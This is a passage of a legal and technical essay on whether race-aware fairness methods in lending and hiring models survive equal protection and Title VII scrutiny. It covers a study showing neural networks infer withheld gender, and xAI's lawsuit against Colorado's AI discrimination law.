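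The city would also have trouble showing that it needed to use race. If it lowered the cutoff to 60 for everyone, it would lend to 92 percent of the white applicants who would repay and 80 percent of the black applicants who would repay. The gap would fall from 45 points to 12. But the city would make another 150 loans to white applicants, and about 60 of those borrowers would default.

Ho and Xiang also wrote that separate thresholds roughly equalize repayment rates, but the method in their figure equalizes access to loans among people who would repay. In the example, this method widens the gap in repayment rates, with Black borrowers' rate falling from 84 to 69 percent while white borrowers' stays at 86 percent.

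### Race as an input, and the limits of accurate statistics

A developer can also include race among the model's inputs and let the model learn how to use it. Ho and Xiang illustrated this with invented data about hiring software engineers. The number of elective computer science courses taken predicts performance well for majority applicants but hardly at all for minority applicants, who took fewer partly because they felt alienated in those classes. A model trained without race rewards the courses for everyone and rejects many able minority applicants. Adding race allows the model to ignore the courses for minority applicants, which makes its predictions more accurate and, by many definitions, fairer.

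The correction can help or hurt an individual applicant. Suppose the corrected model gives majority applicants 60 points plus 5 for each course, and gives every minority applicant 75. With two courses, a majority applicant gets 70 and a minority applicant gets 75. With four courses, the majority applicant gets 80 and the minority applicant still gets 75, even if she learned a great deal in all four. The correction lowers her score by 5 points because of a pattern among other people of her race.

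In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Supreme Court rejected a defense similar to one the developer might raise, that the pattern is real. Oklahoma let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21, and it defended the difference as a traffic safety measure. It cited figures showing that police had arrested 2 percent of men in the relevant age group for driving under the influence, compared with 0.18 percent of women. Men were about 11 times as likely to be arrested, a much stronger relationship than many predictive models rely on. The Court still found the fit between sex and drunk driving too loose to justify the law. It called proving broad sociological propositions by statistics "a dubious business" that is inevitably in tension with equal protection.

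The Court described the 2 percent as a "correlation", which Ho and Xiang rightly call a mistake, since it is an arrest rate. The better reason for the result is that the law restricted all young men to reach a small minority of them. Out of every 1,000 young men, it restricted about 980 whom the police had not arrested. Even when the ratio between groups is 11 to 1, a law that relies on it can be wrong about nearly everyone in the group with the higher rate.

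*Craig* concerned sex and established intermediate scrutiny, so a city that used race would face a stricter test. The Court reasoned similarly in a 1978 case about an employer that charged women more for their pensions because women live longer on average. It held that even a true generalization about a group did not justify the higher charge. Ho and Xiang describe the case as constitutional, but the Court decided it under Title VII.

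Some defenders of race-aware models argue that race is only one of many inputs, as it was in the University of Michigan law school's admissions process, which the Court upheld in 2003. Ho and Xiang did not expect this argument to succeed, because the point system struck down in *Gratz* also combined race with grades, test scores and many other factors. *SFFA* weakened the defense further.

### Race in training only

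Developers can use race while they build a model and then withhold it when the model scores applicants. In one method, they add a penalty to the error that the model tries to reduce during training:

penalty = λ × (average score for Group A − average score for Group B)²

If the averages are 0.6 and 0.4, the squared gap is 0.04, and with λ set at 10 the penalty is 0.4. Increasing λ trades more accuracy for a smaller gap. A second method, called massaging, changes some of the past decisions that the model learns from. Developers turn borderline rejections into acceptances for the disadvantaged group and do the reverse for the other group.

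The finished model never receives an applicant's race, and several machine-learning papers had concluded that such a model cannot commit disparate treatment. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2022) tested this conclusion on neural networks that classify photographs. A network could equalize its results across genders by learning to ignore gender, or by learning to recognize gender and compensate for it.

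They used about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, each with labels such as "male", "smiling" and "attractive". They trained networks to predict one label while equalizing the rate of positive predictions between two groups defined by another label. Nine labels gave 72 pairs, and they tried 12 values of the penalty strength λ for each. They then checked how accurately a simple classifier could recover a person's group from the network's last internal layer. The results indicated that the networks had mostly learned to equalize the rates by inferring a person's group and compensating for it. In 71 of the 72 pairs, a stronger penalty went with more accurate recovery, and the relationship was statistically significant in 62. When the networks predicted attractiveness, the classifier recovered gender with up to 98 percent accuracy.

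Lohaus and colleagues then built a network that does this openly. It produces an ordinary score f and a guess g about the person's gender, and combines them:

F = f + a₁g + a₂

The decision is positive if F is above zero. Suppose g is 1 for women and 0 for men, a₁ is 0.5 and a₂ is −0.2. If a woman and a man both have an ordinary score of 0.1, F is 0.4 for her and −0.1 for him, so she passes and he fails. This amounts to separate thresholds based on inferred gender.

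The open version reproduced the penalized network's decisions about as well as a retrained copy of that network, so it could be used to estimate how a decision would change if the network inferred the other gender for someone. When Lohaus and colleagues replaced each person's g with the typical value for the other gender, up to 30 percent of decisions changed in the most strongly equalized networks. Retraining a network from a different random starting point changed only about 7 percent. With massaging, up to 35 percent changed. But in a test where the penalty had reduced the gap only from 15 to 10 points, few decisions changed, and it was hard to tell whether the network treated the genders differently.

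This is good evidence that withholding a trait does not guarantee that it won't affect a model's decisions. However, gender is unusually easy to recognize in a photograph, and race may be harder to infer from a loan application. Many of the 72 pairs treated traits such as bangs or eyeglasses as "protected", although the researchers repeated some of the work on photographs labeled by race. Because retraining alone changes some decisions, the method can show that a network treats groups differently but does not prove why it rejected a particular person.

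Lohaus and colleagues argue that the open version violates Title VII's ban on different cutoffs, and that a network making nearly the same decisions should also count as disparate treatment. They cite *Hunt v. Cromartie* (1999) to show that inferring a trait is no defense, describing it as a case in which challengers proved that a state used location as a proxy for race. But the Supreme Court sent that dispute back for trial, and the state won in 2001. *Gomillion*, the case about Tuskegee's boundary, would have been a better example.

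They also describe a defense that depends on who is similarly situated. The man and woman in the example appear similarly situated because they have the same ordinary score. If that score is known to undervalue women, a woman with a score of 0.1 may be comparable to a man with a higher score. The defense works only if the developer has evidence of the bias.

### Hellman, Kim and Bent

Legal scholars disagree about whether race-aware training is affirmative action. Jason Bent's 2020 article *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* argues that such training generally involves disparate treatment. As Lohaus and colleagues summarize his argument, a developer who combines racial data with a fairness constraint shows an intention to treat races differently, even if the developer uses the data only in training. Bent also argued that anyone whose result the constraint changes was treated differently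 because of race. He thought the best defense was to present the constraint as an employer's voluntary affirmative action plan. Title VII has allowed such plans when they address a "manifest imbalance" in the workforce, are temporary and do not unduly harm other workers.

Pauline Kim, in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), argued that many race-aware methods are ordinary efforts to avoid discrimination and so need no special justification. A developer makes many choices about data, features and targets, so there is no single correct model that a fairer one departs from. An applicant has no right to the model the developer would have built without thinking about race.

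The photograph study supports Kim against Bent's second argument. If retraining changes 7 percent of decisions by chance alone, comparing one model with another can't establish that a particular applicant lost because of race. Kim's argument doesn't help defend separate thresholds, though, because the white applicant who scored 60 can see without comparing models that he would have received a loan if he were black.

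Deborah Hellman's *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) goes further and defends some uses of race even when the model makes its decisions. She reasons that disparate treatment depends on intent, and that a developer may use race to make a model more accurate for everyone. In the hiring example, the developer aims to stop misreading minority applicants' transcripts. Her account of what makes discrimination wrong is attractive, but it is a risky basis for a government program because the Supreme Court applies strict scrutiny to explicit racial classifications whatever the motive.

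### The remedial ground

A government that uses race needs a compelling interest. Ho and Xiang proposed drawing one from public contracting cases, where courts had sometimes allowed explicit preferences for minority-owned firms. In those cases, the government must have a "strong basis in evidence" that it needs to remedy discrimination for which it bears some responsibility, and the remedy must match the harm. The government typically compares minority-owned firms' share of qualified firms with their share of contracts, then tries to rule out other explanations for any gap. One program let minority-owned firms win defense contracts with somewhat higher bids than their competitors. A federal appeals court struck it down because the studies behind it were too weak, but said it was not laying down a general rule against such studies.

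This approach appeals to computer scientists because it gives them a reason to choose one size of correction over another. Ho and Xiang applied it to *Gratz*. If Michigan could show that its preference for alumni's children and its other past practices had put minority applicants at an average disadvantage of 20 points, it would have grounds for adding 20 points.

They also used the approach to question the separate risk scales for men and women in *State v. Loomis*. Women's recorded rate of reoffending might be lower partly because judges convict them less readily for the same conduct. If so, a separate scale for women would preserve the judges' bias, and a single scale might correct it. The developer has to find out why the groups differ before deciding whether to adjust for the difference.

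*SFFA* left this justification available, since remedying specific past discrimination that broke the law is still a compelling interest. But the justification is narrower than Ho and Xiang hoped. Michigan would now have to show that its past practices were illegal, and a preference for alumni's children may be unfair but legal. An average loss also doesn't show how much each applicant lost. If the average was 20 points, half of the applicants could have lost 40 and the rest nothing. In that case, a bonus for all of them would give many people a remedy for a harm they never suffered.

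In the lending example, suppose the city discovers that one of its officers illegally took 10 points off black applicants' scores from 2019 to 2022, and that the model still uses those scores. The city could add 10 points for every black applicant, but that would include people who had never applied before and so lost no points. It would be better to restore the points to the people who lost them, which requires no racial rule in the model. A race-based remedy is most useful, but also hardest to defend in court, when statistics show the harm but nobody can identify the victims.

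Ho and Xiang acknowledged that the approach would leave many biases uncorrected. An agency whose model was trained on a technology company's hiring records may have no discrimination of its own to remedy. It might then have to either deploy a model it knows will reproduce the company's bias or not use the model. The Court suggested in *City of Richmond v. J. A. Croson Co.* (1989) that a government may act if it has been a "passive participant" in private discrimination, but the government must still identify that discrimination specifically.

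### Auditing, searching and changing the target

An audit uses race only to compare results and changes nobody's score, so a constitutional objection to it would be weak. Ho and Xiang point out that even in *Ricci*, the Court saw no problem with the exam designers interviewing a disproportionate number of minority firefighters to make the exam fairer.

The risk comes from how the city responds to the audit. Ho and Xiang think that revising an algorithm differs from what New Haven did in *Ricci*, because the firefighters had spent months preparing for their exam and people seldom study for an algorithm. Their argument is persuasive if the city changes its model for future applicants. But if the city withdraws loans from people it has already approved because too many of them are white, it is in much the same position as New Haven.

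The city could look for a model with a smaller racial gap in approval rates without using race as an input to any candidate. Suppose it trains 50 models that differ in their random starting points and in the financial records they use. Ten of them predict repayment equally well, but their ratios of black to white approval rates range from 0.60 to 0.78. The city adopts the one with the ratio of 0.78. Every applicant then faces the same formula and cutoff. Some applicants who are denied would have received a loan under one of the other nine models, but they may be of any race, and none of them had a right to that model.

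Such a search can make a model fairer without making it less accurate, but only up to a point. Ho and Xiang draw this limit as a curve, called a Pareto frontier, of the models that cannot become fairer without becoming less accurate. They argue that models built without race will rarely reach the curve. The city may therefore have to accept a larger gap than a race-aware model would leave.

The Office of Legal Counsel's objection to neutral choices made for racial balance would also apply to a search among models, because the city picked the model for its racial results. The city's best answer is that it was looking for the least burdensome of several equally good tools, which Title VII's third step already requires employers to consider. That answer gets weaker as the search grows, because using a computer to try a million models and keep the one with the smallest racial gap does the same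 thing as adding a penalty for that gap in training.

Changing what the model predicts is usually the safest correction, because the city can justify it without mentioning race. Suppose the model predicts whether a borrower will ever miss a payment, but the city mainly cares about being repaid. Black borrowers have less in savings and more often miss a single payment, but they repay in full nearly as often as white borrowers. Predicting full repayment would narrow the racial gap and also serve the city's purpose better. Whether an applicant gained or lost from the change would depend on how likely they were to repay in full.

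A rejected applicant would have to prove that the city changed the target for a discriminatory purpose. Without that proof, the city would need only a rational basis for the change. But a new target can have its own bias. If the city has been quicker to renegotiate white borrowers' loans, full repayment will partly measure how the city treated borrowers.

### The suit against Colorado's AI law

All of this assumes that a developer wants to correct its model. In 2024, Colorado passed a law, SB 24-205, that would have required many developers and users of AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and other important matters. The law defined this as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors people because of a protected trait. It exempted the use of a system solely to expand a pool of applicants, customers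 or participants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The law was due to take effect on June 30, 2026.

xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok, sued on April 9. In xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the equal protection claim concentrates on the exception. The company says Colorado gave it a choice between facing liability for any disparate impact and building a model that favors some groups, which would earn it a safe harbor. It argues that this is a racial preference and that Colorado had no compelling interest, since the law contained no findings about past discrimination. Here the company relies on the contracting cases that Ho and Xiang had hoped would protect fairness methods. It quotes a 2024 decision requiring a government to identify the "who, what, when, where, why, and how" of the discrimination it wants to remedy.

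The lack of findings is a serious weakness if the exception authorizes racial preferences. But xAI reads the exception very broadly. Expanding a pool of applicants ordinarily means getting more people to apply, and the exception does not clearly cover choosing among them by race once they have applied. It also applies only when expanding the pool is the sole purpose, so it seems unlikely to exempt a general-purpose model like Grok from the rest of the law.

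The federal government asked to join the suit on April 24, the first time it had joined a challenge to a state AI law, according to the National Law Review. The Justice Department (2026) also objected to the diversity exception, and it claimed that Colorado violated the Equal Protection Clause by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact. This second argument is much more ambitious because it would threaten many laws without such an exception. It resembles Justice Scalia's objection to Title VII in *Ricci*. But a company could comply with Colorado's law by changing its prediction target or dropping a useless input, and neither change requires it to treat anyone differently by race.

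No court has ruled on these arguments. On April 27, a magistrate judge paused enforcement after xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general jointly asked to suspend the deadlines, Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported. They said legislators might soon replace the law. The pause lasts until 14 days after the court decides xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. According to Mondaq's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation*, xAI has until 28 days after the state adopts its final rules to make that request.

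On May 14 Colorado's governor signed SB 26-189, which replaces the law and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) describes the new law's main duties. Developers must give documentation to the businesses that use their systems, and those businesses must notify people and provide further information after an adverse decision. The National Law Review considers many of xAI's claims moot because the new law drops the duties concerning algorithmic discrimination. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, the privacy group EPIC says more cautiously that some or all of the claims may be moot.

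The equal protection claim looks like one of the weakest that remain, since a duty to explain a rejection does not encourage anyone to use race. But the suit is still open, and the pause also covers the replacement law, according to Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). The state held a hearing on its draft rules on October 26. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for that hearing on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) said the final rules would not appear until shortly before January 1. On that schedule, xAI may not have to file its request until late January.

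Companies that use AI in Colorado remain subject to other discrimination laws in the meantime. The new law also voids contract terms that would make one company cover another's liability for the other's own discriminatory use of these systems (Holland & Knight, 2026). *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports a simpler approach in Connecticut, where the antidiscrimination law has stated since October 1 that using an automated system is no defense to a discrimination claim. An employer there has to answer for a model's rejection of an applicant under the same law that applies when a manager rejects one.
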